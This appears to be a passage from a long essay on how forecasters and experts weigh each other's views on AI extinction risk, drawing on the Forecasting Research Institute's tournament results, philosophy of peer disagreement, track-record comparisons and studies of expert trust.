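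If skeptics can't use their views on extinction to judge alignment researchers, perhaps they can't use their views on AI timelines either, because the two sides dispute those too. But setting aside every disputed opinion may leave no basis for judging anyone. Vavova imagines someone who believes the world will end tomorrow because a fortune-teller read it in tea leaves. You disagree with this person about what counts as evidence, so you would have to set aside your views on that too. She concludes that the deeper a disagreement goes, the less reason you have to regard the other person as a peer, and the less their disagreement should affect you.

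Vavova thinks this leaves you with no basis for comparing your judgment with your opponent's, so conciliationism gives no advice. She doesn't think it entitles you to regard yourself as the better judge. The philosopher Nathan King objects that if you can't tell whether you are more likely to be right than your opponent, you should be less confident in your belief. Vavova replies that King's standard is far too strict. If you met someone who disagreed with you about everything, you would have no neutral reason to think yourself the better judge, so you would have to abandon every belief you have.

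Her reply works best for extreme cases, and the dispute over AI isn't one. FRI's groups gave almost the same probability to powerful AI by 2100. Both gave a 5% chance that by 2030 most people who had thought carefully about alignment would accept a theoretical solution to it, and a 20% chance that AI would have become a sharply partisan issue in America. But they also disagreed widely on some near-term questions. The concerned group gave an 80% chance that the US government would require testing of AI systems before deployment by 2030, while the skeptics gave it 10%. On the METR question about dangerous abilities, the figures were 25% and 1%.

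The two sides therefore have enough common ground to judge each other on questions other than extinction, including forecasts that will soon prove right or wrong. On this basis, a skeptic can reasonably give alignment researchers less weight than superforecasters, and a concerned participant can reasonably do the opposite. Giving the other side no weight is much harder to justify, because it requires more confidence about who reasons well than either group's evidence supports.

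Philosophers haven't settled how much weight people should generally give to their opponents' views. Bogardus, in *A Vindication of the Equal-Weight View*, defends equal weight but finds Elga's and Christensen's responses to apparent counterexamples unconvincing. *From Independence to Conciliationism: An Obituary* accepts that the motive for Christensen's rule is obvious but, as its subtitle suggests, opposes the conclusion drawn from it. Weatherson points out that some of his equally talented and informed friends believe the equal-weight view and others don't, so anyone who accepts it seems to have a reason to doubt it.

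### How distrust can make a split permanent

Even if each person has a defensible reason for discounting the other side, a community where everyone does so can get stuck in its views. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen distinguishes echo chambers from epistemic bubbles. People in a bubble don't hear the other side, so exposure to its arguments may be enough to help them. In an echo chamber, people hear the other side but have learned to distrust it, so more exposure may have no effect or make things worse.

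FRI's participants weren't in bubbles, since both groups could describe the other's case after eight weeks of discussion. They don't look much like members of echo chambers either. Most were satisfied with the people they argued with, and the median concerned participant would have become slightly more worried, moving from 25% to 28%, if superforecasters had become more worried. But a group can still get stuck in its views without being hostile to people who disagree.

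The philosophers of science Cailin O'Connor and James Owen Weatherall have modeled communities of researchers who all want the truth and share their results honestly. In their model, each researcher gives less weight to results from people whose beliefs are further from their own. Some of these communities split into stable camps, one of which keeps believing something false.

A simplified example with three people shows how this can happen. They initially put the chance that a technology is dangerous at 60%, 40% and 10%, and it is in fact dangerous. The first person runs a series of tests, and each result is twice as likely if the technology is dangerous as if it is safe. The other two accept the results only if the tester's current forecast is within 25 percentage points of their own.

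| Starting forecast | After one test | After five tests | After five tests if everyone accepts them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (runs the tests) | 75% | 98% | 98% |
| 40% | 57% | 96% | 96% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% | 78% |

The third person never changes their mind. Five good results would have taken them to 78% if they had trusted the tester, but the tester's view was too far from theirs at the start and moves further away with every result. To the third person, the tester looks more and more like a fanatic. Running more tests won't help, though a result from someone whose view is closer to the third person's might.

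The sharp cutoff makes the split permanent in this example. If the third person gave each result even a little weight, they would reach the same conclusion, but more slowly. So giving an opponent a little weight is very different in the long run from giving them none, even if the two look much the same over eight weeks.

The psychologists Alan Jern, Kai-min Chang and Charles Kemp have shown that people with different background beliefs can follow Bayes' rule and still move in opposite directions on the same evidence. Suppose someone starts at 30%, as Riley does, but suspects AI companies of pressing researchers to sound reassuring, especially when their systems look dangerous. This person might think the five researchers are 30% likely to soften their views if a catastrophe is coming and 20% likely to otherwise. On hearing that the researchers had softened, this person would go up to 39%,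 while Riley would go down to 15%. Both would have calculated correctly. They disagree about why researchers change their minds, and to settle that they would need evidence about the researchers as well as about AI.

### Telling information from deference

Some of FRI's results suggest that the skeptics, at least, were looking for information. Their median forecast would rise to 1% if METR or a similar group found the dangerous abilities it tests for, and to the same 1% if superforecasters became much more worried. The skeptics were evidently willing to believe a test result from people who take the danger of a catastrophe seriously, which a purely social explanation would not predict.

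If a panel of experts chosen by the concerned group confirmed that there was a theoretical solution to alignment, the median concerned participant's estimate of the risk would fall from 25% to 2%, but the median skeptic's would stay at 0.10%. The skeptics might distrust the panel, or they might think that theoretical work on alignment has little to do with whether AI kills everyone. Rosenberg and colleagues note that responses to this question may mostly reflect how closely participants expect the panel's opinions to track real changes in the risk.

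A direct test would have to separate the evidence from the group's reaction to it. FRI could do this by asking Riley about three situations:

| What Riley learns | Informational influence | Normative influence |
|---|---|---|
| There is strong new evidence that AI is safer, and the researchers halve their forecasts because of it | Riley's forecast falls | Riley's forecast falls |
| There is strong new evidence that AI is safer, but the researchers haven't seen it yet | It falls | It stays about the same |
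| The researchers halve their forecasts for a reason that has nothing to do with the risk, such as pressure from an employer | It stays about the same | It falls |

The first situation is close to what FRI's question probably brought to mind, and both explanations predict the same answer. The second would distinguish between the explanations only if Riley could judge the evidence without help. If the evidence were a difficult mathematical proof, Riley might sensibly wait for the researchers to check it, which would look like deference but would be a way of getting information. The third situation avoids this problem because the researchers have learned nothing that Riley could want to know.

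Another test would be to vary who can see the answer. Someone who wants to agree with their circle has less reason to do so in a forecast that nobody in the circle will read, while someone who trusts the circle's judgment should give the same number in private. FRI could also ask its participants for a new forecast when they hear what the alignment researchers have decided by 2030, and for another once they know the researchers' reasons. If Riley dropped to 15% on hearing the result and stayed there after learning that the reasons were poor, that would be good evidence of normative influence.

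## Do track records show which group deserves more trust?

Superforecasters' claim to be trusted on AI risk, unlike that of domain experts, rests on measured accuracy. According to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, a 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues found that superforecasters could predict events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could at 60 days. But their record is mostly on short-range political questions.

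Domain experts know their subject better, but according to *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, they are often poor at forecasting it. The report also says that a superforecaster in one domain won't necessarily be one in another.

Experts may also have chosen their field because they were already worried. In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, Clancy (2024) had to decide which of the XPT's groups to believe to estimate whether faster science is worth the risk of engineered pandemics. He gave the superforecasters about a three in four chance of being right, partly because he thought people who are too pessimistic about catastrophes are more likely to become experts on them. He saw no reason why people who are too optimistic would do well in forecasting tournaments.

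His evidence comes from the XPT's question about natural disasters, such as asteroid strikes, that kill more than 10% of humanity. The third of participants who were most worried about AI gave this a 0.14% chance by 2100, and the least worried third gave it 0.01%. AI doesn't cause asteroid strikes, so some people seem to be more pessimistic in general. This probably doesn't explain much of the gap between experts and superforecasters, though, because the two groups gave almost identical forecasts of extinction from natural causes.

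Clancy also cites two earlier tests. In a 2023 survey by Rhys, academics and superforecasters forecast the effects of development programs two to nine years ahead. Their best guesses were about equally accurate, but superforecasters were better at estimating the range the result would fall in. In a 2014 project led by Gary Ackerman, futurists and biosecurity experts estimated the chances of biological attacks from 2013 to 2022. The midpoints of their estimates add up to 2.75 attacks, and apparently only one happened. Clancy takes this as a slight sign that the estimates were too pessimistic but calls the evidence scant. Even if 2.75 was the right number to expect, there would be one attack or none about a quarter of the time, assuming attacks happen independently.

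### How the tournament's early forecasts turned out

The XPT allows a more direct comparison because both groups answered the same questions. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had known answers, including questions about AI, climate technology and weapons. FRI scored the forecasts on those 38 questions in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

The Forecasting Research Institute found that the most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

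But individual participants didn't beat two simple rules, assuming that nothing will change and assuming that current trends will continue. Many questions concerned unlikely events, which didn't happen, or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of many people's forecasts raised accuracy by about one standard deviation, but even the median didn't beat the rule that trends will continue.

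This matters to the dispute because FRI's skeptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly. Anyone who assumes this will score well as long as little changes, so a good score is weak evidence of whether they would see an exception coming. It also suggests an answer to Clancy, which is that people who underrate unusual events can do well in a tournament where most of the unusual events don't happen.

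AI was an exception to the slow change. Three of the resolved questions were about scores on standard tests of language models: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). Another was about when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. The median superforecaster expected this in 2035 and the median expert in 2030, but AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The table lists the probabilities each group gave to the actual outcomes.

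| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

Both groups underestimated AI, but the superforecasters underestimated it more. Each ratio in the last column is a likelihood ratio in favor of the experts' expectations about AI progress. The four results weren't independent, because progress in large language models contributed to all of them. Multiplying the ratios, which gives about 65 to 1, therefore overstates the evidence. The combined ratio is probably much closer to the 2 or 4 to 1 of a single result.

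The experts lost their advantage on climate technology, where they again expected faster change than the superforecasters did. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tons that year, while the superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The AI and climate specialists were mostly different people, but experts in both fields expected faster technological progress than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate.

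FRI also found that the more accurate participants were about as worried about the long run as the others. The correlations between short-run accuracy and forecasts of the various risks by 2100 were all close to zero. With 169 participants, FRI could have missed a true correlation of about 0.15 in either direction, but would have detected a strong one. The accuracy score also seems to combine all the resolved subjects, so it might hide a link between accuracy about AI and worry about it.

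*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the participants most convinced of AI risk made particularly extreme forecasts about the long run but not about the short run. If worried and unworried people give similar answers about the next two years, scoring those answers can't show which group is right about 2100.

The same paper offers the unflattering explanation that people look for evidence to confirm their beliefs when the result is unlikely to embarrass them. A concerned participant could reply that nobody should expect extreme events in the short run if the danger comes from systems that don't exist yet. The forecasts fit both explanations.

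### Who has underestimated AI progress?

Superforecasters had underestimated AI progress before the XPT. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt tracked forecasts of benchmark scores from 2021 to 2023. Superforecasters on the platform Hypermind underestimated progress the most, while Steinhardt's own predictions and those of the crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, were the best calibrated. By the second year, machine learning researchers' forecasts had improved, but superforecasters' forecasts were still too low.

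More recently, experts have made the same mistake. In a survey that closed in December 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked its LEAP panel how many of the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, AI would solve. The median expert expected the best AI to solve 14% of them in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. FRI's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, and concludes that the median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress. A reader pointed out that the set contained only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. The four leading models before it had solved three between them. The forecast was clearly too low, but a difference of two problems is limited evidence of how fast AI is improving.

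In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results. He concluded that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and only the leaders of AI companies mostly overestimated it. He calls the leaders' error small, though he estimates that what they expected in six months took between six and 18. If accuracy about AI progress determined whom to trust on extinction, these leaders might deserve the most trust, despite their financial interest in the answer.

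Some forecasts of AI progress have been accurate or too high. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that median forecasts were about right on two benchmarks, fairly close on two others, and 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, a test of cybersecurity skills. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, one forecaster who graded her own predictions for 2025 found that they had been somewhat too high on benchmarks and much too low on AI companies' revenue. So the size and direction of the error depend on what people were asked to predict.

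By 2026, superforecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel no longer expected slower AI progress than the experts did. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the panel's answers in spring 2026 with those from nine months earlier. One question asked what level AI would reach by 2040 on a ten-level scale of technological importance, on which credit cards rank at 7 and the rise of humans at 10. Superforecasters' average forecast rose from 7.50 to 7.89, and experts' rose from 7.86 to 8.06.

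Superforecasters also gave slightly earlier dates than experts on two other questions. The median superforecaster expected AI to reach an 80% success rate by 2028 on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, while the median expert expected this by 2030. If AGI arrives this century, the median superforecaster expected it in 2047 and the median expert in 2050. Both groups may still be too cautious. They predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would manage tasks of about three and a half hours with 80% success, and METR measured just over three hours on May 8, before the survey had closed.

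AI experts were modestly more accurate than superforecasters in predicting how fast AI would improve between 2021 and 2025. The difference is smaller on newer questions. Superforecasters have revised their views more than experts have, which counts in their favor as judges of evidence, though their earlier forecasts also needed more correction.

### Predicting what others will say

Nobody can score forecasts on long-run questions yet, so the XPT used intersubjective accuracy as a stand-in. This measures how well people predict one another's forecasts, which FRI could check as soon as the tournament ended. The hope was that people would have to understand the other side's position to predict its answers well. Hadshar mentions evidence that people who are good at this also make more accurate short-range forecasts, but nobody knows whether the same is true of long-range ones.

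In both groups, the people who predicted others best were much less worried. Clancy gives these forecasts of extinction from any cause by 2100:

| Group | Best fifth at predicting others | Worst fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.4% | 7% |
| Experts | 1.1% | 32% |

For AI alone, the best forecasters in each group also gave lower estimates than their group as a whole. According to Hadshar, the best fifth of superforecasters put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.088%, compared with 0.38% for all superforecasters. The best fifth of AI experts, which was only five people, put it at 0.24%, compared with 3% for all AI experts.

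Clancy thinks these participants plausibly understood their opponents' arguments best, which would be a good reason to trust them. But they may only have been best at guessing their opponents' forecasts. People tend to assume that others think like them, and this alone can produce the pattern in the table. Suppose the crowd's median forecast is 1%, and everyone guesses that it is halfway between 1% and their own forecast. Someone who forecasts 0.5% guesses 0.75% and is off by a quarter of a percentage point, while someone who forecasts 31% guesses 16% and is off by 15 points. Both made the same mistake, but the more worried person looks like a far worse judge, and would look just as bad even if the real risk were 31%.

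The XPT's results are consistent with this. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues found that strong believers in AI risk overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of it. They misjudged what others thought and may not have listened well, since participants spent months discussing the questions with one another. But this error doesn't show that the other people's forecasts were right.

Familiarity could also explain why superforecasters scored better than experts. The two groups predicted experts' answers about equally well, so the superforecasters' lead came from being better at predicting other superforecasters. Hadshar notes that superforecasters are a fairly small community whose members have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together. Members of any close group might predict each other just as well.

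FRI's scoring of the resolved questions gives another reason for caution. People with high intersubjective accuracy gave lower forecasts of risk, but people with high accuracy on actual events didn't. Both findings can be true, because the two measures of skill may be only loosely related. Where the measures support different conclusions, the one based on actual events deserves more weight.

People can also easily confuse a prediction of others' views with a belief about the world. FRI revised *Introducing LEAP* after readers pointed out that it had mixed up panelists' own forecasts with their predictions of what the panel would conclude.

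### Does anyone have authority on extinction?

Some critics think neither group's extinction forecasts deserve any authority, however well its members do on other questions. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor made this case in 2024 in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, which they republished in October 2026 because they think today's estimates are no more rigorous. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a skeptic only with past cases, a theory, or personal judgment.

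An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, a set of comparable cases that statisticians call a reference class. Tetlock has argued that even surprising political events, such as the Arab Spring, belong to reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that extinction from AI is far more unusual. Forecasters have compared it with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents, but none of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

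Theory can sometimes make up for a lack of cases. Scientists can estimate the risk of a large asteroid strike partly because they understand the physics of asteroids. There is no comparable theory of what very capable AI will do.

People usually trust someone's judgment because it has been good on similar questions. No such record can exist for extinction, because nobody would be left to score a correct prediction of it. Everyone who predicted that humanity would survive has been right so far, including people who would have said so whatever the danger.

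Forecasting skill can fail to carry over even between fairly similar kinds of questions. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the best AI forecasting systems are now about as accurate as superforecasters on its standard test. But Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that when FRI tested AI systems about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. People may not fail in the same way as AI systems, but two-year questions about elections differ much more from questions about extinction by 2100 than conditional questions do from ordinary ones.

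Narayanan and Kapoor are concerned about governments using extinction forecasts, because governments have to justify burdensome rules to the people affected. For example, a ban on releasing AI models openly would hurt developers who rely on those models, and a probability without a tested method behind it would give them little reason to accept the ban. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to forecasting in general. They accept that extinction forecasts may be useful to researchers and companies, and Narayanan advises FRI's LEAP panel.

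The usual reply is that decisions require some estimate, even if nobody writes it down. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves observe that governments don't worry much about alien invasions. This is sensible only if an invasion is very unlikely, and that judgment about probability has no reference class behind it. Clancy thinks the XPT's figures are the best anyone can feasibly produce and that critics should have to explain why people shouldn't use them by default, but he says this doesn't make the figures correct. The best available guess may still be bad, and if so, people should rely on it less when a policy would be expensive or hard to reverse.

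The choice between the experts' and the superforecasters' forecasts can matter a great deal. In Clancy's model, the experts' forecasts imply a 0.02286% chance each year that engineered pathogens will end civilization, once the technology is widely available. At that level of risk, speeding up science does more harm than good if the future is worth more than about 100 to 500 years of present global well-being. The superforecasters' forecasts imply a 0.00016% chance each year, which raises the threshold to between 20,000 and 100,000 years.

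Even when one group gets more trust, a weighted average still depends heavily on the higher estimate. If the superforecasters get three-quarters of the weight, as Clancy's odds suggest, the average annual risk is about 0.0058%, which is 36 times their own figure. Clancy prefers not to base a decision on this kind of calculation, since he distrusts models that go far beyond historical experience. For the XPT's medians for extinction from AI, the average is about 1% with three-quarters of the weight on the superforecasters and about 2.3% with three-quarters on the experts. A modest difference in track record therefore changes the average much less than ignoring one group would.

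A person who trusts the experts still has to decide which ones. Hanania, a political commentator, points out that a quarter of the researchers in the newest AI Impacts survey answered 1% or below, while another quarter answered 25% or above. He doubts that an outsider can get much guidance from such a divided field. One of his readers replied that a 2% risk of extinction and a 17% risk justify much the same policy, which is to reduce the risk by a large factor.

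The XPT's superforecasters and experts seem to have thought about spending in a similar way. When FRI asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent existential risks, both groups gave the largest share to AI, Hadshar reports. People can therefore agree that the problem deserves more money without agreeing on a probability. This agreement is less useful for deciding on the burdensome restrictions Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind, because a one-in-a-thousand risk and a one-in-four risk could easily lead to different decisions.

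### Why the 2030 questions won't settle it

Many more of the XPT's questions resolve in 2030, and FRI plans to check whether people who do well on them hold different views about existential risk. The answers can't directly test the extinction forecasts. Both groups put the chance of extinction from AI by 2030 at 0.02% or lower, so their forecasts will have been almost equally accurate if humanity is still here in 2030.

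Other questions divide the groups more clearly, but many are informative only if something surprising happens. One asks whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, known for his work on the dangers of superintelligence, will say by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he says so, the result will favor the experts by 9 to 1. If he doesn't, the result will be almost no evidence, favoring the superforecasters by only 99 to 91.

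Questions about AGI also mostly test beliefs about how fast AI will advance, not about what powerful AI would do. A forecaster could correctly predict every benchmark result up to 2030 and still be wrong about whether AI will develop dangerous goals or how well governments will respond.

The METR question comes closer to testing how dangerous AI will be. The concerned group gave the finding a 25% chance and the skeptics gave it 1%, so the finding would favor the concerned group's expectations by 25 to 1, while its absence would favor the skeptics' expectations by only about 1.3 to 1. But even after the finding, the median skeptic would put the chance of a catastrophe at only 1%, because a model that can escape control in a test may never do so outside the test, and one that does may not be able to kill everyone.

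## Do wider samples also trust the experts who agree with them?

FRI's evidence about trust comes from 22 people it chose because they disagreed. That is far too few to show whether people in general are more likely to trust experts who share their opinion of AI. Evidence on other scientific disputes is better, because psychologists have run experiments with much larger samples.

### The same credentials with opposite conclusions

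Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and Braman (2011), in *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus*, asked why the public disagrees about facts on which scientists largely agree. They attributed this to cultural cognition, the tendency to form beliefs about risks that suit one's values. They questioned about 1,500 American adults and sorted them by whether they preferred hierarchy or equality, and whether they put individual freedom or the needs of the community first.

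In the experiment, participants imagined that a friend was thinking of reading a book on a disputed subject (climate change, nuclear waste or laws that let people carry concealed handguns) and wanted to know whether its author was a real expert. Each subject had an invented author with a doctorate and a professorship from leading universities. A randomly chosen group read an excerpt in which the author called the risk high, and the rest read one in which the same author called it low. All participants then rated how strongly they agreed that the author was a trustworthy and knowledgeable expert.

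When the author called the risk of climate change high in the excerpt, people with hierarchical and individualist values were over 70 percentage points less likely than people with egalitarian and communitarian values to accept him as an expert. When he called the evidence unsettled, the egalitarians and communitarians were over 50 points less likely to accept him. The results for handguns and nuclear waste followed the same pattern, though the gaps on nuclear waste were smaller.

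Kahan and colleagues kept the author's credentials the same and randomly assigned the excerpts, so his conclusion must have caused the difference in how each group rated him. A skeptic could trust superforecasters for their record, for their way of reasoning, or because most of them think extinction from AI is very unlikely, and FRI's conditional forecasts can't separate these reasons. FRI's questions also described a group changing its mind, which suggests that something new has happened, whereas Kahan and colleagues gave the author an opinion without any such news.

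But their experiment doesn't measure how much anyone would learn from the author. People might become slightly more worried after reading someone they refuse to call an expert, or not change their view at all after reading someone they accept as one. FRI measures this better because it asks for a probability before and after.

The experiment also doesn't show whether the participants were unreasonable. In the earlier example of Riley and the adviser, a single disagreement left Riley's trust 36 points lower than a single agreement would have. A professor at a leading university warrants more initial trust than the 50% Riley gave the adviser. If Riley begins 90% sure that the professor is reliable, agreement raises this to 94% and disagreement lowers it to 76%. Good credentials reduce the gap from 36 points to 17, but even someone with no bias would still trust the professor more after an agreement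 than after a disagreement.

This doesn't account for a gap of 70 points, but the two figures aren't directly comparable, because one is a change in a single person's confidence and the other is a difference in how many people said yes. If many participants were close to undecided about the author, a modest change in confidence could have changed many of their answers from yes to no.

Researchers have challenged a broader prediction of the theory. If people accept only the experts who suit their values, telling the public about a scientific consensus should push the two sides further apart. Most experiments haven't found this, and some on climate change found the opposite, according to researchers who were in a published dispute with Kahan. Both results could be right, because someone may doubt a single professor whose view they dislike and still take notice on hearing that nearly all climate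 scientists share it. AI risk has no comparable consensus to report, so the case of the single professor is probably the closer comparison.

### Honesty, competence and agreement

Kahan and colleagues asked whether the author was both trustworthy and knowledgeable, which are separate qualities. Someone might think the head of an AI company knows a great deal about AI but exaggerates its power to attract investors. The same person might think a superforecaster is honest and very good at predicting elections but doesn't know enough about AI. People can also distrust someone whose conclusion they share, because they reached it themselves in some other way.

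Doubts about honesty and doubts about competence should affect people differently. Suppose an honest expert correctly judges whether a technology is dangerous 80% of the time. Their warning is evidence of 4 to 1 for danger, and their reassurance is evidence of 4 to 1 against. An honest expert who is right only 60% of the time provides 1.5 to 1 in either direction. Now suppose the first expert has an even chance of being an alarmist who would say "dangerous" whatever they privately thought:

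| How the listener sees the expert | If the expert says "dangerous" | If the expert says "safe" |
|---|---|---|
| Honest, right 80% of the time | 4 to 1 for danger | 4 to 1 against |
| Honest, right 60% of the time | 1.5 to 1 for danger | 1.5 to 1 against |
| Right 80% of the time, but perhaps an alarmist | 1.5 to 1 for danger | 4 to 1 against |

A listener's reaction to reassurance can show which kind of doubt they have, but their reaction to a warning can't, because the last two experts' warnings are equally strong evidence. An alarmist would never say "safe", so an expert who does say it must be reporting what they think.

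FRI asked the skeptics how their forecasts would change if alignment researchers became less worried. This question is informative because a skeptic who considered the researchers able but prone to exaggerate should have found their reassurance convincing. Claire, whose forecast wouldn't have changed at all, seems to have doubted that the researchers' opinions, honest or not, reflect how great the danger is. Most of the skeptics were also satisfied with the people they argued with, so suspicion of bad faith probably doesn't explain why they expected to learn less from alignment researchers than from superforecasters.

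### Whom does the public trust on AI?

Surveys of the public mostly ask about a different kind of trust, which is whether an institution will behave well. The Pew Research Center (2025), in *How the US Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, put many of the same questions to 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts in 2024:

| Answer | Public | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Little or no confidence that US companies will develop and use AI responsibly | 59% | 55% |
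| Little or no confidence that the government will regulate AI effectively | 62% | 53% |
| AI will have a positive effect on the US over the next 20 years | 17% | 56% |

The experts were more than three times as likely as the public to expect good results from AI, but both groups distrusted companies and the government to a similar extent. People can evidently distrust the same institutions and still disagree about where AI is heading.

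Politics affects this kind of trust too. In a 2025 Pew survey, 54% of Republicans and 36% of Democrats trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively. A Republican administration was in office, so people may have been judging the administration more than the government's ability to regulate. Neither survey shows whether worried people believe worried experts, because a person can doubt that AI companies will act responsibly and still believe what their researchers say about the danger.

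Ratings of responsibility measure trust even less directly. In the 2026 Delphi study *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, developers of general-purpose AI scored 4 or 5 out of 5 for responsibility on nearly all the risks. But the study's definition of responsibility combined an actor's obligation and ability to act with its part in causing the harm, so a panelist could have given developers a 5 because they were best placed to fix a problem or because they were its main cause.

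### Who counts as an expert?

People who want to follow "the experts" on AI can also end up following those who agree with them without noticing, because a survey's results depend so much on how it selects experts. Pew surveyed people who had written for or presented at AI conferences, and most of them expected AI to do good. For their Delphi study, MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland surveyed people who work on the harms of AI, who gave most of the risks on the study's list more than a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe.

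These answers don't contradict each other, since someone can expect AI to be good for the country and still see a one in ten chance of disaster. But either "AI experts are optimistic" or "AI experts fear catastrophe" would be an accurate headline. The Delphi team's press release, carried by GlobeNewswire (2026), mostly calls its panel "AI experts", though it also says they specialize in assessing AI risk. The study is clearer, describing them as "AI risk specialists, not forecasters with a track record of accurate predictions".

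Panelists needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantive works on AI governance and risk. Relevant jobs included posts at AI research labs, safety organizations, government AI agencies and think tanks, and university positions focused on AI governance or risk. A computer science professor who works on something else because they think the dangers are exaggerated would usually not have qualified. Only nine panelists worked at a leading AI company.

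The team recruited experts by emailing people from a database it had compiled, asking participants to nominate colleagues, posting a public form for self-nominations, and contacting professional networks. It could track invitations for the first two methods, through which it invited 826 people, and 163 (20%) took part. The other 109 panelists, two in five of the panel, must have come through the form and the networks, where nobody knows how many people saw the invitation and ignored it.

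A difference in willingness to take part can change a survey's result. Suppose 30% of experts think a catastrophe is likely and 70% don't, but the worried ones are three times as likely to join. They would then make up 56% of the panel, so most of the panel would be worried even though most experts aren't. Nobody knows whether anything like this happened, but the researchers say that experts who volunteer for such surveys may be more concerned than experts in general.

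The panelists also rated the severity of a risk only if they claimed expertise in it. Lack of transparency in AI systems was rated by 163 people, and environmental harm by 34. This makes sense if the aim is to use the best-informed judgments, but it also means that people who had chosen to work on a danger decided how bad it was. The ranking changed when all 272 experts picked their three greatest concerns from the full list. Overreliance on AI came eighth, compared with 20th in the severity ratings, so the specialists were apparently less alarmed about it than everyone else.

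The published percentages are averages, so a minority of high estimates can raise them substantially. The panel gave AI systems with dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe. If a quarter of the raters had said 70% and the rest 5%, the average would have been about 21%, even though three-quarters of them thought a catastrophe unlikely. According to the study, its experts diverged sharply on catastrophic outcomes, so "experts judged" doesn't necessarily mean that most of them did.

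Some of this divergence may come from how people interpreted the scale. At least one panelist read the $100 billion threshold for a catastrophe as $20 billion a year for five years, and wrote that AI-assisted scams had already passed that mark. Anyone who adds up ordinary losses this way will give "catastrophe" a very high probability without expecting any single disaster.

Even researchers who know this literature well can fail to distinguish between groups of experts. The Delphi study's introduction says that forecasters in FRI's 2022 tournament put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%. That figure was the AI experts' median. The median among superforecasters, whom most readers would take "forecasters" to mean, was 0.38%.

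#### Did seeing other experts' reasons change their answers?

A Delphi study is meant to let experts learn from one another without pressure from famous or outspoken colleagues. The panel answered in September, October and November 2025. After the first round, the team showed participants charts of everyone's ratings and anonymous comments, some condensed into AI-written summaries. Participants could then revise their ratings, and 214 of the 272 completed all three rounds.

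*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* gives no figures for how far the ratings moved between rounds, but its data are public, so someone could calculate how much weight the panelists gave to advice. Any movement would probably underestimate how persuasive the comments were, because the survey filled in people's earlier answers, and leaving a number alone takes less effort than changing it.

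In the published comments, panelists reacted differently to the other experts' views. One credited the other experts with clarifying that companies deploying AI were mainly responsible for polluting the information ecosystem. Another saw that the panel considered certain actors fairly safe from the effects of overreliance, decided that this underrated the danger, and moved further from the panel's view. A third wrote, "It may not be consensus, but I stand by my rating". The team selected these comments for clarity and variety, so they don't show which reaction was most common.

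Because the comments were anonymous, the study also couldn't test trust in particular groups. Participants knew only that a comment came from a fellow panelist, so they couldn't defer to alignment researchers or discount people from AI companies. If they gave more credit to comments they agreed with, they did so based only on the conclusion and the argument.

By the final round, the panel agreed most about who was highly vulnerable and who was mainly responsible, and least about the chance of catastrophe, especially from dangers with no historical record, such as AI pursuing its own goals. The researchers suggest that adversarial collaboration might resolve disagreements that the Delphi method could not. FRI's project was an adversarial collaboration on almost exactly this question, and the two sides ended it about as far apart as they began.

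### An experiment that would test this for AI

No published experiment appears to have repeated Kahan and colleagues' climate change experiment with AI risk, or to have attributed the same warning about AI to different people. Field's experiment varied what respondents read but not who was supposed to have written it, and everyone at the Harvard event heard the same speaker.

Such a study would be fairly easy to run. Researchers would first ask a large sample of the public for their own estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. About a week later, so that people are less likely to remember their exact answer, each participant would read one short article, picked at random from six:

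| Description of the author | Puts the risk at 10% | Puts the risk at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment researcher with ten years' experience | Article 1 | Article 2 |
| Superforecaster with an excellent record | Article 3 | Article 4 |
| No description | Article 5 | Article 6 |

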